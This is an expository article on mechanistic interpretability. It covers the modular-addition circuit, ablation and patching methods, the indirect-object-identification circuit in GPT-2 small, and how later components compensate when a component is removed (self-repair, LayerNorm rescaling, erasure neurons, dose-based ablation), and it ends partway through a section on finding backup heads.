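# Phenomena in pretrained language models that toy algorithmic networks lack

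## A fully explained toy network and the tools for studying larger ones

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computation a trained neural network carries out, based on its weights and internal activity. Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in some experiments, whole numbers) and scores every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the data. No one specifies the procedure the network learns, so researchers have to recover it afterwards.

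Researchers have had the most success explaining toy algorithmic networks, which are small networks trained from scratch on one exactly defined task. Pretrained language models, which are trained to predict the next token across a large body of natural text, have been much harder to explain, partly because they are larger and partly because their parts behave in ways that the toy explanations gave no reason to expect. Some of these behaviors may come from scale and natural data, while others may be missing from toy networks only because of how researchers designed those networks. Telling the two apart requires a close look at a toy network first.

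### Addition on a circle

The best-known case is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 5 plus 4 is 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer to add modulo the prime 113. Its input is three tokens, the numbers a and b and an equals sign, and its output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network has a single layer, with four attention heads feeding an MLP, a block of 512 neurons. It memorised its training examples early but began to answer unseen ones correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking, and Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the final network to explain it.

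They found that the network turns numbers into angles. For some whole number k, the frequency, it represents a by the cosine and sine of wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles, and the wrap-around comes free, since a full turn changes nothing. The network holds only cosines and sines, not the angles themselves, so it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

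sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The attention heads and the MLP supply the products on the right. The output weights then score each candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc

This last step doesn't require multiplying inputs again, because cos wc and sin wc are constants that the output weights can store. The score reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c equals a+b modulo 113.

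Consider 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1. Each unit is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The cosine of the sum is therefore 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and its sine, by the other identity, is 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the angle for 2. The scores for all seven candidates are as follows, first with one frequency and then with more added.

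| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but with 113 candidates the margin is tiny. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer eight places away scores 0.998. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two waves separates it from the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

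The account covers nearly everything this network does. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with that sum, the test loss (the measure of error on unseen pairs) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the unexplained 5% was, if anything, slightly harmful. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in one frequency, and replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. For a harsher test, they used the account's prediction that only ten directions in the MLP's output matter, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from blind guessing among 113 answers. Four more networks, started from different random weights, learned the same algorithm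 with their own sets of three or four frequencies.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that networks built much like this one often learn a different algorithm. They named the algorithm above the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), a Clock circuit has to multiply the two inputs' coordinates, whereas a Pizza circuit starts by adding the two points on the circle as vectors. That vector sum shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle, so in a Pizza network the right answer's score depends on a − b. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two algorithms by holding a − b fixed and measuring how much of the score's variation remains. Zhong and colleagues report 0.85 for a Clock network and 0.17 for a Pizza network. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks adding modulo 31 all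 scored between 0.976 and 0.990, well on the Clock side. Zhong and colleagues also found that modest changes in width or attention strength switch a network from one algorithm to the other, and that some networks run several imperfect Pizzas in parallel.

Later work by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explained how the single-frequency neurons combine into a clean answer. They trained a simpler network without attention to add modulo 23. Each of its 512 neurons settled on one frequency, all 11 possible frequencies appeared, and within each frequency the neurons' phases spread evenly around the circle. Each neuron alone gives a noisy signal, but the even spread makes the noise cancel in the sum, which He and colleagues compare to majority voting. Toy networks, like language models, can therefore distribute one computation over many units,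 but in this toy network a short formula describes all of them.

### What the designers of the toy left out

Five features of the training setup matter for any comparison with language models.

- The network has one task. Every input is an addition problem, and the weights serve no other purpose.
- All inputs are equally frequent. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and used every one of them in every update, so no pair was rarer than another.
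- Every question has one certain answer. The network can push the probability of the right number almost to 1, and it never gains anything by hedging.
- Weight decay is strong. This is a pressure that shrinks all weights at each step, and here its coefficient was 1. Late in training it stripped out the memorised examples and left the general algorithm. Without weight decay or some substitute, the networks never generalised.
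- There is no LayerNorm, the step that rescales a transformer's internal vectors to a standard size. Language models have it throughout.

The toy network's clean structure is partly due to weight decay. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which silences neurons at random during training, instead of weight decay. At a dropout rate of 0.2, those networks used eight or nine frequencies, and the cosine sum explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in their scores. They suspected two causes, too little training and the redundancy a network needs when any neuron may be silenced, but did not separate them.

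### The transformer as a running sum

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual way of describing larger models. At each token position the model keeps a vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a representation of the token. Every component (an attention head, an MLP block or a single MLP neuron) reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so the final vector is the starting one plus everything the components have added. Information written early stays there unless a later component adds its negative.

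Attention heads move information between positions. For the current token, a head assigns each earlier token an attention weight and adds a transformed copy of the information at the high-weight positions to the current position. Which positions a head attends to and what it copies depend on separate sets of parameters, so researchers can study them separately. The heads in a layer work independently in parallel. MLP blocks process each position separately.

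A final matrix converts the last residual stream into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary. The model turns logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged, but a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. Researchers often track the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one.

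The final residual stream is a sum and the last matrix is linear, so each logit is also a sum, with one term per component, called that component's direct effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. It contributes +1 to the logit difference in favour of the other name, whatever the rest of the model does. Probabilities are less convenient because the same 2-logit increase can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

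LayerNorm slightly complicates the split into direct effects. Before each read of the residual stream, including the last, the model divides the vector by its size, which depends on all the components together. The split is exact only if we hold that divisor fixed.

### Ablation, patching and circuits

Measuring only direct effects also misses a great deal. A head in an early layer may have no direct effect on the logits and still be indispensable because a later head relies on its output. To find such dependencies, researchers have to intervene on the network.

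The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output and records how the answer changes. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, which is easy, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may depend on the usual average. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of inputs. Resample ablation uses its output on a different input, and researchers repeat it over many such inputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean and resample ablation can give different results, because in a nonlinear network the effect of inserting an average activation need not equal the average effect of inserting many different activations.

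The choice of replacement partly determines what the experiment measures. Suppose a head's output carries two facts, that the next word is a name and that the name is Mary. Zero ablation deletes both, while mean ablation over prompts that all end in a name deletes only the second. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed the same thing in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carried only information about token positions, which is identical for every input. That connection is essential under zero ablation but makes no difference under resample ablation.

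Activation patching generalises resample ablation. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations, then run it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's output replaced by the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component deals with the difference between the prompts. The test can't identify components that handle what the prompts share, such as being in English. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of the swap matters. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run, as here, shows which components are necessary, while putting clean activations into a corrupted run shows which are sufficient. When either of two components can do a job alone, corrupting one at a time reveals neither. Path patching is a narrower version that changes only what one component receives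 from another.

A positive result from these methods still needs careful interpretation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, lists earlier findings that show why. For example, the layer where patching locates a fact may not be the best layer to edit, and patching part of an activation can change behaviour by switching on a normally dormant pathway. The study adds a control that compares each ablation with an arbitrary disturbance of the same size at the same place.

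Researchers use these tools to look for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. They test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how well the remainder performs. This measure is called faithfulness, and it is most often the circuit's logit difference divided by the whole model's.

### The name circuit in GPT-2 small

The most studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and described it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). In the IOI task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples,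 the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because a sentence like this can continue in many ways, whereas a modular addition problem has only one correct answer.

The algorithm attributed to the model has three steps: find all the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Attention heads carry out these steps at different positions in the sentence.

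At the second "John", two duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Two induction heads produce similar information less directly. An induction head normally continues repeated patterns, so if B followed A earlier, it makes B a more likely prediction when A appears again. It depends on previous-token heads, which store information at each position about the token before it. In the example sentence, the position of "went" holds the information that "John" came before it, and the induction heads at the second "John" use this to locate "went". Wang and colleagues were surprised that the output of these heads serves here to mark "John" as a repeat rather than to predict that "went" will follow.

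In the next stage, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) at the final word, "to", attend to the second "John". They read what the earlier heads wrote there and pass it to the name-mover heads, which then attend less to John. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from altered sentences to separate two signals in the S-inhibition heads' output, one for the name itself and one for its position. The output mostly encodes position. Reversing the name signal cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position signal cut it to −0.99, which means John now had the higher logit, and reversing both cut it to −3.16.

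In the last step, three name-mover heads attend to the names in the sentence, mainly to Mary (0.59 of their attention on average), and copy whatever they attend to into the output. Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately by feeding name representations directly through each head's output weights. For the name-mover heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

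The full circuit has 26 heads and a faithfulness of 87%, meaning its logit difference falls 0.46 short of the model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, which preserved grammatical information. They left the MLPs in place and did not explain them, although removing every MLP after the first layer destroys the behaviour.

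That 87% is much less robust than the 95% for modular addition. Miller and colleagues re-ran the test with small changes of method. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit outperformed the full model. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but often fails to match it on a given sentence. Wang and colleagues required a good circuit to stay close to the model when both lose the same heads. Their circuit did so for heads chosen at random, but not for some sets found by deliberate search, whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09, most of the original logit difference.

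Recovering the missing percentage points of faithfulness can also take many more connections. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a standard model needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness on IOI, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. A counterpart trained on adversarial inputs needed only 2,000 to reach 95%, which suggests that the long tail of small contributions depends on how a model was trained as well as on the task. In the addition network, by contrast, all the useful computation used just ten directions.

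Some of the 26 heads have no counterpart in the addition network. A few lower the correct name's score, and several others take over name-moving only when the usual name movers are removed. Later work on pretrained models has found neurons that adjust confidence without changing the answer, many rare and weak features, and activity that standard feature dictionaries cannot reconstruct. It has also found arithmetic done by combining many heuristics, circuits whose stated algorithm fails on altered prompts, and mechanisms that change with the wording of the prompt.

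## How later components make up for one that is removed

Removing the addition network's ten useful directions made it perform worse than random guessing. In a comparable experiment on the name circuit in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-mover heads at once to check whether they had missed any other heads doing the same job. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then measured the direct effect of every remaining head again. Several heads that had contributed a little before the ablation now contributed most of the answer. They picked out eight of these, using an arbitrary cut-off of a 2% effect on the logit difference, and named them backup name movers. Only four of the eight behave like ordinary name movers. Two attend equally to Mary and John and copy both names, one copies mainly John, and one attends to the second "John". The two negative name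 movers, which normally lower the right name's logit, also contributed to the recovery. One lowered the logit less, and the other began to raise it.

Ablating heads one at a time reveals almost none of this compensation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a ranking based on single ablations scored 0.60 at separating the eight backup heads from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ranking made after removing the name movers scored 0.94.

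### Whole layers and factual recall

In *The Hydra Effect*, a team at Google DeepMind looked for the same behaviour on a different task and in a larger model, a 32-layer model from the Chinchilla family with 7 billion parameters. The 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements, and stopped just before the fact, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, the team tracked the logit of the model's most likely next token. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time at the last position, replacing its output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn, and averaged the results.

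One experiment compared each layer's direct effect, which is its own contribution to the logit, with its total effect, which is how far the logit falls when the layer is ablated. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. It ought to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

To find out why, the team measured every layer's direct effect again after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 sharply increased the contribution of attention layer 20 but hardly changed the other attention layers. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads in place of lost ones. Many late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

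Across all the prompts, compensation was roughly proportional to the direct effect of the ablated layer. The relationship was tightest at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. Compensation was incomplete at every layer after the 13th. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. When earlier layers were ablated, attention layers contributed considerably to the response, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLPs. The model was trained without dropout, which rules out dropout as a general explanation for backups, although Wang and colleagues had suggested it for GPT-2.

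A small total effect does not prove that another component has taken over. *The Hydra Effect* illustrates this with the model y = x + f, where x is the component under study and f is everything that responds to it. Ablating x leaves the output unchanged in two different cases. In one, f always equals −x, so the output is always zero and x never affects it. In the other, f is zero while x is intact and supplies the missing value once x is ablated, so x produces the whole output until it is removed.

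### Single heads on ordinary text

A whole layer is a lot to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of language. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads while models read ordinary text, up to a million tokens of it. Their models included GPT-2, Llama-7B and several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models that share the same training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured

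self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Ablating it removes that contribution, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative result for a helpful head means that later components did worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda treat as breakage and leave aside.

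Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda concentrated on the 2% of tokens where each head's effect was largest. They found that in all the models, later components made up for the removal of many later-layer heads. The repair was usually incomplete, leaving a small but noticeable drop.

Beyond that, they found little regularity. The amount of repair differed widely between heads in the same layer. Even for a single head in Pythia-410M, it ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head had contributed on others, where the ablation improved the prediction. For another head with a substantial direct effect, the size of that effect barely predicted how the logit would change. The tidy line at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model therefore seems to result partly from the narrow task, or from averaging over a whole layer. Rushing and Nanda doubted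 that any single mechanism could explain such uneven results, and they identified two that contribute.

### LayerNorm enlarges what is left

Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer of Pythia models, where attention and MLP work in parallel. No head or MLP comes after them, so only the final LayerNorm can respond to their removal.

Let r be the final residual stream, u the direction that the output matrix assigns to the correct token, and S the LayerNorm scaling factor, which is proportional to the length of r. The token's logit is then r·u/S. Ablating a last-layer head adds some vector h to the stream and changes the scaling factor to S′, so the new logit is (r + h)·u/S′. Direct effects use the original factor, which means that h·u/S is ΔDE. The new logit therefore equals (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE), and subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

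Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

If the ablation shortens the residual stream, S′ is smaller than S and LayerNorm enlarges everything that remains. Even a small change in scale can offset much of the loss. For example, if a token has a logit of 15, the ablated head has a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02, then the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.29, even though no other component has changed its output.

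This kind of repair does much less to preserve the correct token's lead over its competitors, because LayerNorm enlarges their logits too. If the second most likely token has a logit of 13 and the head does not affect it, removing the head raises that logit to 13.26 and lowers the correct token's to 14.79. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.53, so rescaling has restored only 0.03 of the 0.5 that the head contributed to it. Rushing and Nanda make a similar calculation for a gap of 10 logits, where rescaling by the same ratio adds 0.2.

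Ablating a head that strongly promotes the correct token tends to reduce the residual stream's norm, because the head's output usually points in the same direction as those of other components promoting that token. The replacement output, taken from unrelated text, rarely does. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been promoting that token.

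Whether this counts as repair depends on how one defines the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda, like most researchers, hold the scaling factor fixed when they calculate it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared that calculation with one that subtracts a head's output from the final stream and then recomputes LayerNorm. In GPT-2 small, the two results differed by an average of 49% of the size of the recomputed effect. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model to use a constant scaling factor, which made it slightly less accurate, and the two results for that copy were identical. If the direct effect includes rescaling, the head in the example above had a direct effect of 0.21, so the example shows no repair.

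### Neurons that stop erasing

In the second mechanism, later components partly cancel an earlier one. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. The head's direct effect is 1, but the two together contribute only 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 and the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call the neuron's normal behaviour erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure. As with LayerNorm, no component has learned to replace the missing head.

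*The Hydra Effect* found erasure in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced much of it to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, on the tokens where that layer repaired the most, picked out the neuron that repaired the most. This neuron typically had a negative direct effect that became less negative after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole was raising the correct logit. In Llama-7B, they studied a head on the 2% of tokens where it mattered most. On more than 40% of those tokens, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect.

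The neurons responsible vary with the text. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the layer's neurons barely change after an ablation, while the other 40% make small changes that largely cancel out. In Llama-7B, only the top repairing neuron was, on average, an eraser, so the mechanism may matter less there than in the smaller models.

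Erasure is also common in models with nothing ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, consecutive layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones). How strong the correction was also depended on the strength of the earlier layer's output. A correction that shrinks with its target will look like self-repair in an ablation experiment. But GPT-2 has self-repair and erasure neurons without showing this pattern between consecutive layers, so the pattern can't be necessary for either.

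### How much each mechanism accounts for

Rushing and Nanda separated the mechanisms by adding up the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers and attributing the remaining repair to LayerNorm. LayerNorm offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers and models, on the tokens where that head mattered most.

That number is rough. On some tokens the self-repair was many times the direct effect, so Rushing and Nanda capped each token's share between 0% and 100% before averaging. They note that the result could partly mean LayerNorm more than made up for the head on 30% of tokens. They also sometimes describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, then 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the self-repair. They gave no overall share for erasure neurons because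 small changes to the experiment would have altered it too much.

Later measurements put LayerNorm's share far lower. On true-or-false questions, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (*When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, 2026) returned to the IOI task and split the repair exactly into its sources. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, they zeroed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name. The repair totaled 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from increased contributions by other heads and MLPs and 0.32 from weaker copy suppression, leaving about 0.14 for LayerNorm.

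They also ran the test on six Pythia models, removing a similar amount of direct effect from each. The last two columns of the table below give the total repair and LayerNorm's part of it, as percentages of the direct effect removed.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed (logits) | Fall in logit difference | Total repair | LayerNorm's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 15% |
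| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 6% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 4% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 7% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 1% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 6% |

Much of the disagreement about LayerNorm probably comes from what each group measured. Rushing and Nanda tracked only the correct token's logit, which can be large, and rescaling increases it in proportion to its size. The two later studies tracked the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer, where most of that increase cancels. LayerNorm is thus a substantial cause of self-repair in single logits but, on the tasks tested so far, a minor cause of self-repair in the logit difference.

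The table also shows repair declining with size. The three smaller models made up for slightly more than the whole loss, while the three larger ones made up for less than half. Backup heads were still active in the large models. When Gupta and colleagues stopped the most responsive heads in the 12B model from adjusting, the logit difference fell by a further 0.30, although the net change in direct effect across all the later heads they counted was only 0.07. They suggest that more heads respond in larger models and partly cancel one another. One head accounted for 90% of the helpful response in the 1B model, while it took 34 heads to account for the same share in the 12B model. It is too early to generalise about size, since there is only one trained network at each size and the prompts all come from IOI templates. The 7B Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the lost logit on factual prompts,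 while the slightly smaller Pythia model restored 32% here.

### Importance scores based on ablation

Self-repair makes ablation an unreliable measure of how much a component contributes. In the 1B Pythia model, an extreme case, the ablated heads contributed 0.8 logits in favour of the right name, yet removing them increased the model's margin in favour of that name. A researcher who relied on the ablation score alone would conclude that these heads were harmful.

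Repair varies by head, token and type of ablation, so it can change the ranking of components, which makes it harder to correct for than a uniform reduction in scores. Rushing and Nanda are still not very worried about circuit discovery, which only requires deciding whether a component belongs in the circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and they still stand out after losing much of their score. The risk is greater for borderline components and for narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete, as the 5% drop showed for IOI. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that induction heads and previous-token heads are not repaired, in which case ablation scores would exaggerate their importance relative to name movers.

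A component's direct effect is not a safe substitute for its ablation score. It leaves out indirect effects and fully counts output that a later neuron erases. A large direct effect with a small ablation score is a useful warning, but it does not show whether later components replace the component's output when it is removed or erase that output when it is present.

Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the length of the residual stream the most, or holding LayerNorm's scaling factor fixed during the ablation. They also suggest using path patching instead of replacing a component's output everywhere. Researchers can't use these precautions to find a backup that becomes important only after the main heads are gone. To find one, they have to know which heads are the main ones, remove them together, and measure the others again, as Wang and colleagues did.

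The same masking occurs when engineers compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Gupta and colleagues reduced the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits each, using a deliberately crude method. The heads' direct effect fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54, so a test of the model's answers would have missed most of the damage. With a better method, 55% of the damage reached the output in the 410M model and 91% in the 12B model. A compression scheme that looks harmless in a small model may therefore harm a large one.

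## Whether backups are switched on by damage or already at work

The word "backup" suggests a head that sits idle until the main heads fail, but two papers from 2026 disagree about whether this is accurate. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that seem to compensate were active all along, and that ablation only changes what they respond to. *Conditional Co-Ablation* treats backups as dormant and offers a method for finding them. The difference matters in practice because a researcher could in principle find an active component in the intact model, but could find a truly dormant one only after damaging the model.

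### Varying a signal instead of deleting it

A single ablation can't show whether a component switches on at some level of damage or responds in proportion to the damage throughout. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They asked four instruction-tuned models (7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether short factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the right verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens.

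In each model they found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that carry much of the verdict. Giving these neurons the activations they have on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement, and m the average of its activations on the statement and its partner. A dose λ sets the activation to

m + λ(a − m)

At λ = 1 the neuron's activation is unchanged. At λ = 0 the neuron has the same activation for both statements, so it no longer distinguishes true from false. At λ = −1 it has the activation it would normally have for the other statement, so it indicates the wrong verdict.

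On this scale, every ordinary ablation gives a dose that the experimenter did not choose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so that m is 2. Zero ablation on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which is twice as far from neutral as a full swap. On the false statement it gives a dose of +2, which makes the neuron's signal for "false" stronger than normal. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 when a pair's two activations are close together, and Ahmad and colleagues recorded doses as large as 5.1. Resampling from other prompts in the same task gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the other statement is true or false. Uncontrolled doses like these could explain some of the irregularity that Rushing and Nanda found in self-repair.

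With the core held at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of a later component by replacing its activation with the one it has on the partner statement and recording how far the margin fell. (They took the replacement from a run in which the core had the matching dose for the partner.) A positive contribution supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. They report that the contribution follows a straight line:

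E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and γ measures how strongly it responds to the core. A component with a positive γ is called a relay, and one with a negative γ is called a counterweight. The table gives the fitted contributions, in logits, of two counterweights in Mistral.

| Dose of the core | Layer 31 neuron (own −0.393, γ −0.398) | Layer 24 neuron (own 0.095, γ −0.093) |
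| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (untouched) | −0.79 | 0.00 |
| 0 (neutral) | −0.39 | 0.10 |
| −1 (swapped) | 0.01 | 0.19 |

A researcher whose ablation corresponded to dose 0 would see the layer 31 neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 and record it as self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the neuron follows the same rule before and after the ablation, and subtracts less because the core supplies less. Their account extends the erasure that Rushing and Nanda saw in late neurons to a range of doses. It also explains why some counterweights eventually support the right verdict, since they still oppose the core when it signals the wrong one.

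### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions downstream of the core, 54 of which were single MLP neurons. A direction here is a fixed vector that the model adds to the residual stream in varying amounts. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the directions, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. That ratio may not hold for other components, because the researchers selected directions whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

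The figure of 68 is also weaker evidence for straight-line responses than it appears, because a direction counted if its slope passed a significance test, which didn't measure how straight the response was. The evidence for straightness comes from doses of +½ and −½, which Ahmad and colleagues left out of the fit. At those doses, the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model, and were typically off by 9% of a direction's range. However, joining the measured points on either side predicted the same values about four times better, by a standard measure of squared error, and a quadratic curve did about six times better. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that these tests show a smooth response but can't distinguish a straight line from other smooth curves.

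A smooth response is still evidence against a component that stays flat and then switches on, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Each point averages several hundred pairs of statements, so a component that switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair could also produce a smooth average.

The weights provide some independent support. A later direction tends to have a steeper slope when the weights it uses to read the residual stream align more closely with the core's output vector (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models). The connection is therefore built into the trained network. Alignment predicts only how strongly a direction responds, so an experiment is still needed to tell whether the direction helps or opposes.

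Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their main experiments cover only one task and one answer position, and that the response levels off when the dose goes beyond −1. They do not rule out a component that barely responds in the intact model and activates only under ablation.

### Counterweights in the name circuit

They then repeated the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using two of the three name-mover heads as the core. The prompts in each pair were the same sentence with the two names exchanged. Ten heads of the known circuit lie in later layers, where the swap can affect them. Seven of these had a reliable and roughly linear response, and all seven were counterweights: five backup name movers, the remaining name mover and one negative name mover.

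Head 7 in layer 10, a negative name mover, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13. The circuit's other negative name mover had a curved response, apparently because it reacts to the core largely through head 7. When Ahmad and colleagues added head 7 to the core, the curve straightened and its slope nearly quadrupled. The last two of the ten heads, both backups, had slopes indistinguishable from zero.

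These results depend somewhat on the details of the fit. Without the untouched dose, two of the reachable heads fail the test and one head that the swap can't reach passes it. With another way of choosing the replacement activations, all ten heads pass.

### Finding heads whose importance grows

*Conditional Co-Ablation* looks for a head that matters little now and much more once the main heads are gone. Its score compares two ablation effects:

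growth = (effect of ablating the head with the main heads removed) − (effect of ablating it with them present)

Each effect is the variance of the logit changes across the whole output distribution, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Unlikely tokens therefore contribute little, and a uniform shift in all the logits contributes nothing. A head that is important in both conditions scores near zero because the subtraction cancels the effect it already had. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the right answer, but the researcher has to specify the main heads.

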